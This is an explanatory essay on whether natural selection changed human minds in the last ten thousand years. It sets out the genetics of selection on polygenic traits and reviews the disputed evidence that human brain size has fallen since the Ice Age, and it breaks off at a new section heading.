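# Did Human Minds Change Genetically in the Last Ten Thousand Years?

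## What is claimed, and who disagrees?

Biologists and anthropologists disagree about whether human minds have changed genetically since farming began, some 12,000 years ago. For decades the usual answer was no. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould said in 2000 that "there's been no biological change in humans in 40,000 or 50,000 years", and that people had built all of culture and civilisation "with the same body and brain". The physicist Gregory Cochran and the anthropologist Henry Harpending argued the opposite in *The 10,000 Year Explosion* (2009). They claimed that civilisation had sped up human evolution, that minds had changed as well as bodies, and that these changes had helped to shape history.

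Gould's remark appeared in a management magazine, *Leader to Leader*, according to the anthropologist Edward Hagen, who reviewed Cochran and Harpending's book (Hagen (2009), in *Human natures*). It was an opinion rather than a research finding, but McAuliffe (2009), in *They Don't Make Homo Sapiens Like They Used To*, described it as the consensus of both the public and leading biologists. Gould based it on the fossil record. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he said that successful species "tend to be stable for long periods of time", and that evolutionary change comes when one species branches off from another. In his view, humans, at about 200,000 years old, were still in their stable period.

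That theory, punctuated equilibrium, is about the forms of species over very long periods. A trait's average could rise or fall for a few hundred generations without contradicting the theory, so it supports "no biological change" less than Gould's wording suggests. Hagen thinks Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin also had a moral motive, which was to deny racism a biological excuse. If nothing had changed since people left Africa, the peoples of different continents could not have evolved to differ. But change since then need not have made them different, because a whole species can change together.

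### Four claims

Much of the quarrel comes from running together claims that need separate evidence. There are at least four:

1. Natural selection changed human genes in the last ten thousand years.
2. Some of the variants that changed affect cognition.
3. The change in those variants altered what people could do, such as how well they reasoned or how far ahead they planned.
4. That alteration helped to cause large historical events, the Industrial Revolution above all.

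One can accept any of these claims and reject the next. A variant that affects cognition might become more common while its effect stays too small to notice. People might also become somewhat better at planning in a century when coal prices and patent law mattered far more. Explaining who holds which view requires a little genetics first.

### The genetic terms

An *allele* is one of the alternative versions of a stretch of DNA. For example, in most early humans the gene for lactase, the enzyme that digests the sugar in milk, shut down after weaning, but some people carry an allele that keeps it working for life. Everybody has two copies of most stretches, one from each parent, and an allele's frequency is its share of all the copies in a population.

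*Selection* happens when an allele becomes more common because it helps its carriers survive or reproduce. Once people in some places kept cattle, adults who could digest milk had a food that others lacked, and the allele for lifelong lactase production spread. Geneticists call selection directional when it favors change in the same direction for many generations.

Alleles also become more or less common by chance, which is called *genetic drift*. Suppose only two people in a village of forty carry a harmless allele, and neither happens to have children. The allele disappears from the village when they die. Drift is strongest in small populations.

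*Heritability* is the share of the variation in a trait, in a given population and environment, that goes with genetic differences. It is easy to misread as a measure of how far genes build the trait. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, give the example of legs in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990). Genes specify legs, but nearly everyone is born with two, so there is almost no variation to explain and the heritability of having two legs is zero. Height varies, and much of that variation goes with genetic differences, so its heritability is high.

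Researchers use a *genome-wide association study*, or GWAS, to find which alleles are associated with a trait. They measure the trait in a large sample of living people, then test each of many places in the genome for alleles that are more common in people who have more of it. Hundreds of these studies, including some on skin colour, have used samples from the UK Biobank, a database of British volunteers.

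A *polygenic score* adds up the effects that a GWAS estimated for the alleles a person carries. Someone with two copies of an allele worth 0.3 and one copy of an allele worth 0.1 scores 0.7 on those two places in the genome. The score can also be calculated from DNA in skeletons. *The evolution of skin pigmentation-associated variation in West Eurasia* reports scores for 1,158 people who lived between 45,000 and about 700 years ago, and the score for dark skin fell over that time. But the anthropologist John Hawks points out in *How human evolution has been speeding up* that patterns of association between neighbouring variants differ from one population to another, so a score built on living Britons may predict poorly for people long dead.

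The last term, *population structure*, covers differences in allele frequency that come from ancestry and migration. They can look just like selection. About 4,500 years ago, herders from the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas moved into Europe and came to supply between 40 and 80 per cent of the DNA there. The geneticist David Reich explained to Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, that almost every allele in Europe changed in frequency, and that selection need not have been involved. Anyone who compared skeletons from before and after would find thousands of alleles that selection seemed to have favoured, when their frequencies had changed because different people had arrived. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*, for example, traces the height difference between northern and southern Europeans to differing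 amounts of steppe ancestry, not to selection.

### Who holds which claim

Hardly anyone now denies that selection changed human genes. Tooby and Cosmides, who defend a universal human nature, already accepted in 1990 that milk digestion and resistance to malaria were local adaptations. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) tested DNA from 7,244 people in five regions of the world and found 31 strong signals of selection. In a larger study of Europe and the Near East, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) found hundreds. Gould's position survives only as a view about how much humans have changed. According to Zimmer (2026), in *Nature Is Still Molding Human Genes, Study Finds*, some researchers still think that evolution has not altered humans much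 in ten thousand years.

The geneticist Steve Jones of University College London says that human evolution in the developed world is "genuinely over", but his argument is about the present and does not support Gould's claim about the past. According to PBS's *Are We Still Evolving?*, Jones reasons that at least 98 per cent of babies in rich countries now live long enough to have children, and family sizes vary little, so natural selection has few differences to act on. Neither condition held in a Bronze Age village or in England in 1600.

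There is less agreement about variants that affect cognition. Akbari and colleagues report that alleles now associated with higher intelligence-test scores became more common in West Eurasia. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* describes a similar rise in a genetic score for general cognition across 3,244 ancient people from the same region. It also reports that alleles tied to language, in a set of DNA regions that had evolved quickly in human ancestors, stayed level throughout, so the rise did not extend to every mental trait. The two teams drew on overlapping collections of ancient genomes, so their agreement counts for less than two independent results would. Still, it is hard to reconcile with "the same brain" if Gould meant the phrase to cover gene frequencies.

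The geneticists who measured the rise disagree with Cochran and Harpending about whether people's abilities changed. Cochran and Harpending wrote in their book that farming favoured people who were more selfish, hardworking and self-denying than hunter-gatherers. Hagen, a fairly friendly reviewer, found that they had provided no evidence for this. Harpending told PBS that about half the book would probably turn out to be wrong. The geneticists are far more cautious. In *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, a press release on the work of Akbari and colleagues, the Broad Institute states that the results "do not mean that Europeans evolved to be smarter or healthier". Reich, the study's senior author, has speculated that the alleles may have acted through something like a readiness to put off rewards, but he called that hand-waving.

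The historical claim has the fewest defenders. Cochran and Harpending hold it in a general form. The economic historian Gregory Clark made the best-known case about industrialisation. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), he argued that the rich of pre-industrial England had more surviving children than the poor and so spread, by culture or perhaps by genes, habits that were useful in industry. One difficulty for a genetic version is that Reich told Patel his team saw no selection on the test-score alleles in the last 2,000 years, when he had expected it to be strongest. An older genetic change might still have mattered later, once other conditions were in place, but that is a different theory from Clark's.

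### The case for one human design

The most careful argument that human minds share the same basic plan everywhere comes from Tooby and Cosmides. It rests on how the parts of complex organs must fit together, not on fossils. Changing the design of almost any part of a car engine will stop it from working, but the radiator hose can be any colour. They think the mind, like the body, consists of many such organs, and sexual jealousy is one of their examples. Hundreds or thousands of genes carry the instructions for each organ of this kind.

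If two different designs existed in one population, each depending on its own set of genes, people with different designs would have children together. Each parent passes on a random half of their genes, so a child would get part of the instructions for each design and a working version of neither. Tooby and Cosmides use sex as an example. If only women carried the genes for female organs and only men carried the genes for male ones, their children would be random intermediates, mostly unable to reproduce. In fact, both sexes carry nearly all the genes for both designs, and a gene on the Y chromosome acts as a switch between them.

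Suppose a complex design needs particular alleles at 50 places in the genome, each with a frequency of one half and inherited independently. The chance that an egg or a sperm carries all 50 is (1/2)⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. Selection cannot build on a combination that practically nobody has and that reproduction breaks up in the next generation. Neighbouring genes on a chromosome are inherited together for a time, but Tooby and Cosmides know of no case in humans where a hundred working genes have been. A complex design can therefore persist only if nearly everyone carries the genes for it.

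The psychologist Steven Pinker told PBS that something as complex as a new emotion or cognitive ability could not have evolved in the short time since people left their ancestral environments.

The argument seems right, and Cochran and Harpending accept it in their book for new complex adaptations. But it concerns the design of mental mechanisms and applies little to differences of degree. Tooby and Cosmides acknowledge that single genes can spread easily, as can genes that turn an existing mechanism up or down. They imagine a mechanism for aggression that everyone shares, with a threshold that varies, so that some people become aggressive more easily. They list verbal skills and memory among the traits that vary this way. They also think it unlikely that the best setting for average arousal, or for the threshold of anger, is the same everywhere, and they allow that selection may have made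 populations differ in degree, though slowly and only under stable conditions and relative isolation.

Reshuffling does not harm a trait of that sort. If a thousand alleles each add a little to memory, a child who inherits a different mix from either parent still has a memory, though perhaps a slightly better or worse one. Small changes in allele frequency also add up. If a thousand such alleles have equal effects, are inherited independently, and each rise in frequency from 50 to 51 per cent, the number of copies the average person carries rises from 1,000 to 1,020. The standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) is about 22 copies, so the average score rises by 0.9 of a standard deviation. The trait can therefore shift this much without any new organ, and with each allele only one percentage point more common than before.

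Tooby and Cosmides also argue that a trait with high heritability is probably not an adaptation, because selection uses up heritable variation as the better allele spreads until everyone has it. One could infer that mental traits which still vary a good deal never mattered much to survival. Even if that holds for the distant past, it doesn't rule out selection on those traits in the last ten thousand years. Tooby and Cosmides themselves call heritable variation the raw material of future adaptations, and farming was just the kind of change that could have caused selection to act on it.

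Hagen concludes that the two camps disagree less about facts than about what counts as important, and he uses milk as an example. Tooby and Cosmides treat the allele for lifelong lactase production as a minor exception. Cochran and Harpending credit it with the spread of the Indo-European languages. By their figure, dairying yields about five times as many calories per acre as raising cattle for meat, so herders who could live on milk multiplied. Their account may well be wrong, but it illustrates that the size of a genetic change is a poor guide to the size of its consequences, and that a gene could have changed history without affecting how anyone's mind works.

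### From the first farms to 1800

Selection acts over generations, so the dates below are accompanied by generation counts. These assume 29 years per generation, as Akbari and colleagues do. The dates for farming, the Bronze Age and the steppe migration follow Reich's.

| Date | Event | Generations before 1800 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–9000 BC | Farming begins in the Near East | 370–410 |
| from 6500 BC | Farmers spread across Europe | about 290 |
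| around 3000 BC | The Bronze Age begins; Mesopotamia has cities and writing | about 165 |
| around 2500 BC | Steppe herders move into Europe | about 150 |
| AD 1 | Rome rules the Mediterranean | about 60 |
| around 1450 | Printing with movable type begins in Europe | 12 |
| from about 1760 | Britain industrialises | 1 |

Over the whole span, the world's population grew more than a hundredfold, from a few million to roughly a billion. Most of the four hundred generations had passed before anyone kept records from which historians could work out who left more children. One theory holds that selection prepared England for industry from about 1250 onwards, a period of nineteen generations.

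## How fast can natural selection shift a mental trait?

Nineteen generations could be more than enough time for selection to change a mental trait, or far too little, depending on how strong the selection is and whether one gene or many thousands affect the trait. The arithmetic can be done by hand, and it rules out some accounts of how minds changed without any evidence from skeletons.

### One allele

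Geneticists measure the strength of selection on an allele by its *selection coefficient*, s, the proportional reproductive advantage that goes with the allele in each generation. If s = 0.01, an allele leaves 101 copies in the next generation for every 100 left by an equal number of copies of a rival allele.

The simplest way to track an allele is by its odds. An allele with frequency p has odds of p/(1−p), which is the number of copies of it for each copy of the alternative allele. At a frequency of 10 per cent, there is one copy for every nine of the alternative. The odds grow by a factor of 1 + s each generation, so with s = 0.01 the ratio becomes 1.01 to nine after one generation and 1.0201 to nine after two. Over 100 generations, the odds grow by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, from 0.11 to 0.30, which corresponds to a frequency of about 23 per cent.

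Each allele in the table starts at a frequency of 10 per cent, and the calculation leaves out random changes in frequency. Four hundred generations is roughly the time from the first farms to 1800.

| Advantage (s) | After 19 generations | After 100 | After 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10.2% | 10.9% | 14% |
| 0.01 | 11.8% | 23% | 86% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 94% | almost 100% |

An allele with a selective advantage of one in a thousand would spread little in the whole history of farming. Bell (2010), in *Fluctuating selection*, quotes an old estimate that it would need nearly 5,000 generations to rise in frequency from 1 to 50 per cent. Because of such calculations, biologists believed for about a century that they could not hope to observe selection as it happened. Field studies have since changed their minds. Bell writes that selection coefficients of 10 per cent are not unusual, though researchers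 tend to look where they expect selection and to publish when they find it.

The time selection takes also depends on the allele's starting frequency. An allele with a 1 per cent advantage that starts at one copy in ten thousand takes about 930 generations, or 27,000 years, to reach a frequency of one half. A mutation of that strength that first arose among early farmers would still be rare. An allele with a 5 per cent advantage and the same starting frequency would reach one half in about 190 generations, or 5,500 years.

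### Thousands of alleles

Most traits that vary by degree depend on a great many alleles. Milligan, Hayward and Sella (2025), in *When should adaptation arise from a polygenic response*, cite estimates that run from a few thousand variants for ordinary blood measurements to more than 100,000 for height. Nobody can track that many odds separately, but breeders of plants and animals have a shortcut, the *breeder's equation*:

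R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the gap between the average parent and the average member of the population, counting each parent once for every child. R, the response, is how far the children's average moves from the previous generation's average. h² is heritability, or strictly the part of it that comes from alleles whose effects add up.

The equation follows from how children resemble their parents. If a couple score 10 points above average and h² is 0.5, their children will average 5 points above the mean, because the parents' scores reflect genes, upbringing, health and luck, and the children inherit only the genes. Olito derives the equation in *Quant. Gen. IV* by averaging this relationship over all the parents, which gives R = h²S. Human parents also pass on habits and money, so family resemblance overstates h² unless researchers allow for them.

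Suppose a mental trait has h² = 0.5, and people one standard deviation (SD) above average have 2 per cent more surviving children than average, while people one SD below have 2 per cent fewer. S is then 0.02 SD, and R is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 SD per generation, or 0.15 of an IQ point. If h² and S stay the same for n generations, the total shift is n × h² × S, as LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* explains. After 100 generations, or 2,900 years, the average has risen by one SD, or 15 IQ points.

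No one living through selection this weak would have noticed it. If people had two surviving children on average, a hundred people one SD above the mean would have had 204 instead of 200. Biologists usually measure stronger selection than this. *Environmental Coupling of Selection and Heritability Limits Evolution* (Wilson, Pemberton and colleagues, 2006) gives 0.16 as the median strength of directional selection in the literature, eight times the figure used here. *Evidence of directional and stabilizing selection in contemporary humans* (Sanjak, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2018) reports that an extra SD of education was associated with about 6 per cent fewer children among British women in the UK Biobank, an effect three times as strong as the example and in the opposite direction.

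### Why no new mutation is needed

As with the thousand memory alleles earlier, the frequency of each allele hardly changes while this happens. Suppose 10,000 variants affect the trait equally and the favourable version of each has a frequency of 50 per cent. With a heritability of one half, each favourable copy adds 0.01 SD, or 0.15 of an IQ point. Since one SD brings 2 per cent more children, one copy brings 0.02 per cent more, so s is only 0.0002. After 100 generations, each favourable allele has gone from 50 to 50.5 per cent. The average person then carries 10,100 favourable copies instead of 10,000, and the extra 100 copies add 15 IQ points.

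Selection has also used up almost none of the variation. The variation that an allele contributes is proportional to p(1−p), which has fallen from 0.25 to 0.249975. A person with every favourable copy would be 100 SD above the original average. No such person will ever exist, and the effects would surely stop adding up long before that, but the figure gives an idea of how much further selection could shift the trait. David Reich made the same point about height when he told Dwarkesh Patel that someone with the taller version of every variant would be the height of a tall building.

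Breeders have tested how far selection can shift a trait using existing genetic variation. In Illinois they began selecting maize for protein and oil in 1896. The starting plants had 4 to 6 per cent oil, and *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize* reports that a hundred generations of selection produced one line with 20 per cent and another with 1 per cent. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, adds that the lines selected for higher levels were still responding at the end, and that most of the change came from variation in the founding plants, though later mutations contributed some. Broiler chickens bred in 2001 weighed nearly 4 kg at eight weeks, against 0.8 kg for a 1957 strain, and at least 80 per cent of the difference was genetic.

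Such experiments make it hard to argue that ten thousand years is too short for selection to shift a mental trait. They are a poor guide to how far natural selection shifts a trait in that time, though, because a maize breeder picks the same kind of plant every year for a century, and natural selection may be less consistent.

### What slows selection down

The selection in the worked example would raise the average by four standard deviations, or 60 IQ points, over the 400 generations since farming began. That is hard to believe, and the most likely mistake is the assumption that selection stayed constant.

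Selection can change direction and undo some of its earlier effect. One variant of the TYK2 gene raises the risk of severe tuberculosis. Reich told Patel that selection raised the variant's frequency to 9 or 10 per cent in West Eurasia and then, in the last 3,000 years, lowered it again, possibly because tuberculosis had become endemic. If selection favours a trait for sixty generations and opposes it equally for the next forty, only twenty generations' worth of change remains. Bell thinks selection usually reverses like this in nature. Across many species, populations have changed little more over 300 generations than over ten, as one would expect if selection were often strong and kept changing direction.

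Selection may also favour an intermediate value of a trait, so that individuals on either side of it do worse. Hayward and Sella (2022), in *Polygenic adaptation after a sudden change in environment*, think natural selection more often works this way, with occasional shifts in the best value, and is unlikely to push a trait in one direction for very long. After a shift, the population average closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap in each generation. If the best value jumps by one SD and the fraction is 2 per cent, the average starts off at 0.02 SD per generation, covers 87 per cent of the distance in 100 generations, and moves very little in the next 300.

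The evidence that this applies to mental traits is thin. Sanjak and colleagues tested 64 combinations of sex and trait in modern Britons. In 47 of them, people near the middle tended to have more children than a straight-line trend would predict, though the effect was weak. For education in both sexes and for women's scores on a reasoning test, people near the middle tended to have fewer children than the trend would predict.

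One reason a middle value can be best is that a trait has drawbacks. Breeding for meat weakened the legs of broiler chickens, and dairy cattle became less fertile as breeders selected for other traits. Hill reports that legs improved when poultry breeders began selecting for sound legs as well, so such a trade-off may slow a change without preventing it. The alleles behind a trait can also be harmful themselves. Harpak and Przeworski (2021) point out in *The evolution of group differences in changing environments* that even if being tall were an advantage, carrying too many height-raising alleles might increase the risk of cancer.

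When traits go together, it is also hard to tell which one selection is acting on. When Sanjak and colleagues adjusted for the age at which women had their first child, more education went with slightly more children instead of fewer. The apparent selection against education seems to have been mostly selection for starting a family early.

Hardship is a further complication. In the best-known case, among sheep on the Scottish island of Hirta, heavier lambs survive better and birthweight is heritable, yet average birthweight did not rise over twenty years. Wilson and colleagues found that selection was strong but heritability was low in harsh years, and the reverse in good years. Allowing for this cut the predicted rise by a fifth, from 0.024 to 0.019 kg per generation, but did not eliminate it, so something else must also have held birthweight back. The pattern is not universal. Husby, Visser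 and Kruuk (2011) found in *Speeding Up Microevolution* that selection and genetic variation could increase together in a wild bird population. So nobody can assume that famines either slowed or sped up selection on human minds.

Finally, genes can change while the trait stays the same. Suppose, as Harpak and Przeworski do, that mothers in one population are poorly fed and their babies are born too light. The best birthweight hasn't changed, so selection favours alleles for heavier babies, and these alleles make up for the poor diet. If early farmers' diets harmed their children's mental development, alleles for ability might have spread in the same way without making anyone cleverer than their hunter-gatherer ancestors.

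### Does time matter more than numbers?

Patel suggested to Reich that selection may have needed a large population to act on, and that the world first had one in the Bronze Age, with perhaps 50 million people. Reich thought this unlikely. Drift outweighs selection roughly when an allele's selective advantage, s, is less than one divided by the population size. For 1,000 people that threshold is 0.001, so a reasonably common allele with a 1 per cent advantage will spread much as it would among a million. A larger population lets selection act on advantages of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, but alleles with such small advantages need roughly 10,000 or 100,000 generations to spread, far more than the 400 or so since farming began.

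Time also matters more than population size for a trait like the one in the worked example, which is affected by 10,000 variants, each with an s of 0.0002. In a population of 1,000, the frequency of each variant would change mostly at random. But the effects of these random changes largely cancel out when added together, while selection on each variant pushes the trait in the same direction. Over 100 generations, drift would typically shift the average by about 0.2 SD, compared with 1 SD from selection.

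Larger populations produce more new mutations, and this is the basis of the opposite claim. Hawks, in *Our new paper on why human evolution accelerated*, traces the idea to Darwin, who noticed that breeders with large herds were more likely to find a useful variation, and to the geneticist R. A. Fisher, who confined it to cases where useful mutations are extremely rare. For example, flies given low doses of pesticide in a laboratory develop a patchy resistance from slight changes in many genes. When farmers spray a whole region, a single mutation that gives almost complete resistance sometimes appears. Perhaps one fly in a billion has it, and no laboratory keeps that many flies. Even a useful mutation usually dies out by chance. Its probability of spreading is only about twice its selective advantage, so about nine in ten mutations with a 5 per cent advantage disappear.

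For traits that depend on one particular mutation, Hawks appears to be right that population size made a great difference. Reich accepts that small populations may have to wait for such a mutation, like the one for digesting milk, but he thinks the wait is short once there are about a million people. His own figures suggest it is longer. At 30 new mutations per person, a million people produce 30 million in each generation, spread over three billion positions in the genome, so any given position changes about once in 100 generations. If nine out of ten such mutations are then lost, the wait is about 1,000 generations, compared with about 20 among 50 million people.

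Selection on mental traits acts mostly on variants already present in the population. Even among the places in the genome where Akbari and colleagues detected selection, only about a third involved new mutations, according to Hawks.

Three thousand years is therefore enough time for a shift of a whole SD, and England's nineteen generations before 1800 are enough for a fifth of an SD. Very mild selection could produce either shift, but it would have to keep the same direction throughout and act on the ability to think and plan, not on something that merely shares its genes, such as the age at which women start having children. The dispute is about whether selection met these two conditions.

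## Have human brains shrunk since farming began?

Skulls are the only direct physical record of past brains. Most anthropologists who have compared old skulls with recent ones think brains have shrunk by about a tenth since the last Ice Age, but a minority think they have hardly changed.

A skull's *cranial capacity* is the volume of the space that held the brain, measured in cubic centimetres (cc). The most direct way to measure it is to fill the skull with seed or water. For many old collections, researchers have only the outside length, breadth and height, so they subtract the bone thickness and estimate the capacity with a formula. A small error in thickness can greatly change the estimate. Hawks (2011), in *Selection for smaller brains in Holocene human evolution*, calculates that a typical skull with the same outer dimensions but walls 5 mm thinner would hold about 180 cc more, which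 is more than most estimates of the entire decline.

### Henneberg's skulls

The best-known case for a decline is the anatomist Maciej Henneberg's *Decrease of Human Skull Size in the Holocene* (1988), which compiled measurements of about 9,500 male and 3,300 female skulls, mostly from Europe and North Africa. Average capacity was highest in the Mesolithic, the time of Europe's last hunter-gatherers, at 1,593 cc for men and 1,502 cc for women. By modern times it had fallen to 1,436 cc for men and 1,241 cc for women, losses of 10 and 17 per cent.

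Hawks lists Henneberg's estimates for European men period by period, in a series with slightly lower values:

| Period | Average male capacity |
|---|---|
| Mesolithic | 1,567 cc |
| Neolithic and Copper Age | 1,496 cc |
| Bronze and Iron Ages | 1,468 cc |
| Roman | 1,452 cc |
| Early Middle Ages | 1,449 cc |
| Late Middle Ages | 1,418 cc |
| Modern | 1,391 cc |

The Mesolithic average comes from only 35 skulls, and the Neolithic one from 1,017. If we start from the Neolithic, men lost 105 cc, or 7 per cent, instead of 176 cc. Since Henneberg wrote in 1988, ancient DNA has also shown that Europe's first farmers were mostly newcomers from the Near East, so the biggest drop in the table may have happened because one people replaced another. The next drop may likewise be due to the arrival of the steppe herders. But the averages kept falling after the Bronze Age, when there was no replacement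 on that scale in Europe.

The evidence from other regions is thinner. In northern China, male cranial capacity fell from 1,510 cc some 6,000 years ago to 1,400 cc today, but the ancient samples contain only 10 to 20 skulls each, and capacity may differ by 100 cc between northern and southern China today. In Australia, male capacity fell from 1,405 to 1,272 cc, based on 19 old skulls and 23 recent ones. A similar fall in southern Africa is based on 12 early skulls. A large series from Nubia, dating from 3,400 to 600 years ago, has no clear trend. Hawks accepts a decline in Europe, China, Australia and southern Africa but doubts that anyone can yet extend it to the whole world.

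### A sudden fall 3,000 years ago?

In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (2021), DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues took the decline as established and tried to date it. They compiled data on 985 skulls of apes, extinct human relatives and modern humans from the last ten million years. They then used *change-point analysis*, which fits a line made of straight segments and estimates where its slope changes. By their estimate, the increase in brain size sped up 2.1 million years ago, slowed somewhat 1.5 million years ago, and reversed about 3,000 years ago. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the reversal runs from about 1,000 to 5,000 years ago.

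They calculated that brains then shrank fifty times faster than they had once grown. Their fitted slope implies a loss of 11 per cent in 3,000 years, from about 1,460 cc to their modern average of 1,297 cc. That is roughly one standard deviation (SD) in a hundred generations, the same pace as in the worked example of mild selection on a mental trait. Brain size has a heritability of around 0.9 in twin studies, so by the breeder's equation, even weaker selection than in that example would be enough. People with brains one SD smaller than average would need to have only about 1 per cent more surviving children, so the speed of the decline is no reason to disbelieve the result.

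DeSilva and his colleagues proposed a cause based on the date. By 3,000 years ago the world had over 100 million people, and some of them had been using writing for two thousand years. A farmer in such a society could rely on a smith for tools and a scribe for last year's grain accounts, so he didn't need to know everything himself. Groups can also make better decisions than any of their members, so on their hypothesis a society could become more intelligent even as its members' brains shrank. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and once people could draw on what others knew, those with smaller brains might have needed less food with little disadvantage.

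The paper draws a parallel with ants, which also farm, divide up work and make decisions collectively. Among certain fungus-growing ants, species with larger colonies have smaller brains. But the paper also cites other ants in which larger colonies go with larger brains, so ants would have provided a parallel whether human brains had shrunk or grown.

Hunter-gatherers are a bigger difficulty. If the Australian figures are right, brains shrank as much there as anywhere, among people who had no farms, cities or writing. DeSilva and colleagues acknowledge that brains shrank in such populations and reply that hunter-gatherers have complex social networks too. But they presumably had such networks 30,000 years ago as well, when brains were at their largest.

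### The reanalysis

Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, argued that these skulls could not be used to date such a recent change. They counted 578 specimens in the last time slot, 100 years ago, but only 23 from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, scattered over Algeria, England, Mali, China, Kenya and elsewhere. Complex societies arose at different times in different places, so if shared knowledge shrank brains, the decline should have begun earlier in some regions than in others, and a pooled sample cannot show that. The "modern" end of the sample also included 165 skulls from Australian hunter-gatherers, which are poor evidence for the effects of city life.

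They then repeated the analysis on modern humans alone. To keep the recent skulls from outweighing the rest, they replaced the skulls from each century with their average. They found no change point in the last 300,000 years, and none when they looked only at the last 30,000. Even with the original skulls, a significance test that the 2021 paper had not reported did not support a change around 3,000 years ago. They concluded that human brain size had been "remarkably stable" since our species began.

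Their case against the date is much stronger than their case that brain size stayed stable. Averaging by century gives the only skull from one century as much weight as several hundred from another. A fall in the last few thousand years would appear as just a few low points at the end of a long, noisy series, so a test could easily miss it. They also report almost the same slope, with the same margin of error, for the 300,000-year and the 30,000-year data. The margin should be far wider for the shorter period, so at least one of those results is probably a mistake.

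### The reply

DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023) replied in *Human brains have shrunk*, conceding that recent skulls had dominated their sample. They added 16 skulls from the last several thousand years, dropped a nineteenth-century collection that its owner had used to promote racial theories, and corrected some errors, including a skull they had counted twice. They then compared averages instead of looking for a change point again. Mean cranial capacity was 1,458 cc in the 136 modern humans from before 11,700 years ago and 1,304 cc in recent people. An older compilation of 5,288 recent skulls from 122 populations gives a recent average of 1,349 cc, which still leaves a gap of 109 cc. DeSilva and colleagues put the decline at 100 to 150 cc, up to about one standard deviation.

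The finding that skulls from before 3,000 years ago were larger on average than later ones is good evidence against the claim that brains did not shrink, but it does not show that they shrank around that time. If brains had been shrinking slowly since the Ice Age, the earlier skulls would be larger on average for almost any dividing date. Henneberg's averages for Europe look more like a gradual decline than a sudden one, and more than half of the loss since the Neolithic came after the early Middle Ages. Geography may also explain part of the difference. Hawks warned that Ice Age skulls come disproportionately from Europe, where heads are still larger than the world average.

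Researchers still disagree. In *If humans are getting smarter, why are our brains shrinking?* (Live Science, 2026), Villmoare said he saw no evidence of any meaningful change since people acquired their modern form. DeSilva said his laboratory's data, by then from more than 5,000 skulls, showed a clear global trend. Hawks said brains had shrunk in some populations over the last 15,000 years. Hawks's position fits the evidence best. Some decline in Europe is likely and a similar one elsewhere is plausible, but nobody has shown that the decline began 3,000 years ago.

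### Bodies, food and climate

Henneberg thought that brains had shrunk because skeletons had become lighter all over, and that selection need not have acted on the brain at all. Hawks tested a version of this idea with a formula for how selection on one trait changes another:

change in brain size ÷ change in body mass = r × (genetic SD of brain size ÷ genetic SD of body mass)

Here r is the genetic correlation between the two traits. Nobody has measured it in humans, so Hawks used the ordinary correlation, about 0.29, and chose other values that favoured the body-size explanation. This gave a loss of 4.3 cc of brain for each kilogram of body mass lost. Average body mass has fallen by less than 5 kg since the late Ice Age, which would remove about 22 cc. For lighter bodies to explain a loss of 150 cc, people would have had to lose 35 kg.

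Height might account for more of the decline. Hawks's rate is 9.5 cc per centimetre of height. Most evidence indicates that European heights changed little over the last several thousand years, but in one set of northern European skeletons, men became 7 cm shorter between the early Middle Ages and the eighteenth century. At Hawks's rate, that would explain all of the 58 cc fall in the table's average over the same period.

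Poor food could have shrunk brains in two ways. Selection may have favoured people whose brains used less energy, or badly fed children may have grown smaller brains with no genetic change. In 2011 Hawks thought stunted growth was the less likely explanation, because the brain reaches 90 per cent of its adult size very early and its size is so heritable. But diet can still change the average for a highly heritable trait. Height is also highly heritable, and it has risen a great deal in countries that became better fed. Hawks has since told Live Science that brains grew again in industrialising countries over the last 150 years, or about five generations, probably mostly because of nutrition. If better food can enlarge brains that quickly, the worse diets of early farmers could have shrunk them just as fast.

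The climate explanation goes back to *Brain Size, Cranial Morphology, Climate, and Time Machines* (Beals, Smith and Dodd, 1984), which proposed that living in cold regions had changed the shape of the head and, with it, the capacity of the skull. In *Climate Change Influences Brain Size in Humans* (2022), Jeff Stibel, who also worked on DeSilva's reply, compared 298 skulls from the last 50,000 years with climate records. Brains were smaller in warm periods, and the decline seemed to begin about 15,000 years ago, as the ice retreated. Warming could explain an early fall, but most of the warming was over by the time farming spread across Europe, and Henneberg's averages kept dropping for thousands of years afterwards. A researcher who worked on *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo* told Archaeology that the environment influences body size much more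 than brain size (*Scientists Investigate Climate's Impact on Human Evolution*).

Selection may have acted on the brain itself, but geneticists have found no sign in ancient DNA that it acted on the genetic variants associated with brain volume in people today.

### Would smaller brains have mattered?

Among living people, those with larger brains do slightly better on intelligence tests. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 brain-scan studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. The result depends on which studies one includes and how one combines them, so they tried many combinations and got correlations from 0.10 to 0.37. Large single samples give similar figures. Moodie, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Brain maps of general cognitive functioning*, cite 0.275 in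 a sample of 18,363 people.

A correlation of 0.24 means differences in brain volume are associated with about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. A person whose brain is one SD larger than average scores, on average, 3.6 IQ points higher. If the same relationship held between past and present populations, a loss of 100 to 150 cc would have lowered the average score by two to four points. The rise in alleles associated with higher test scores that Akbari and colleagues report for West Eurasia could therefore have happened while brains were shrinking.

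Even two to four points is probably too much, because a relationship between individuals doesn't necessarily hold between groups. Neanderthals had the same average skull capacity as Ice Age humans, 1,459 cc. In Henneberg's modern sample, women's skulls hold 14 per cent less than men's, which is a larger difference than most estimates of the decline since the Ice Age. Yet men and women today get about the same average scores on intelligence tests.

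## Did human evolution speed up after farming began?

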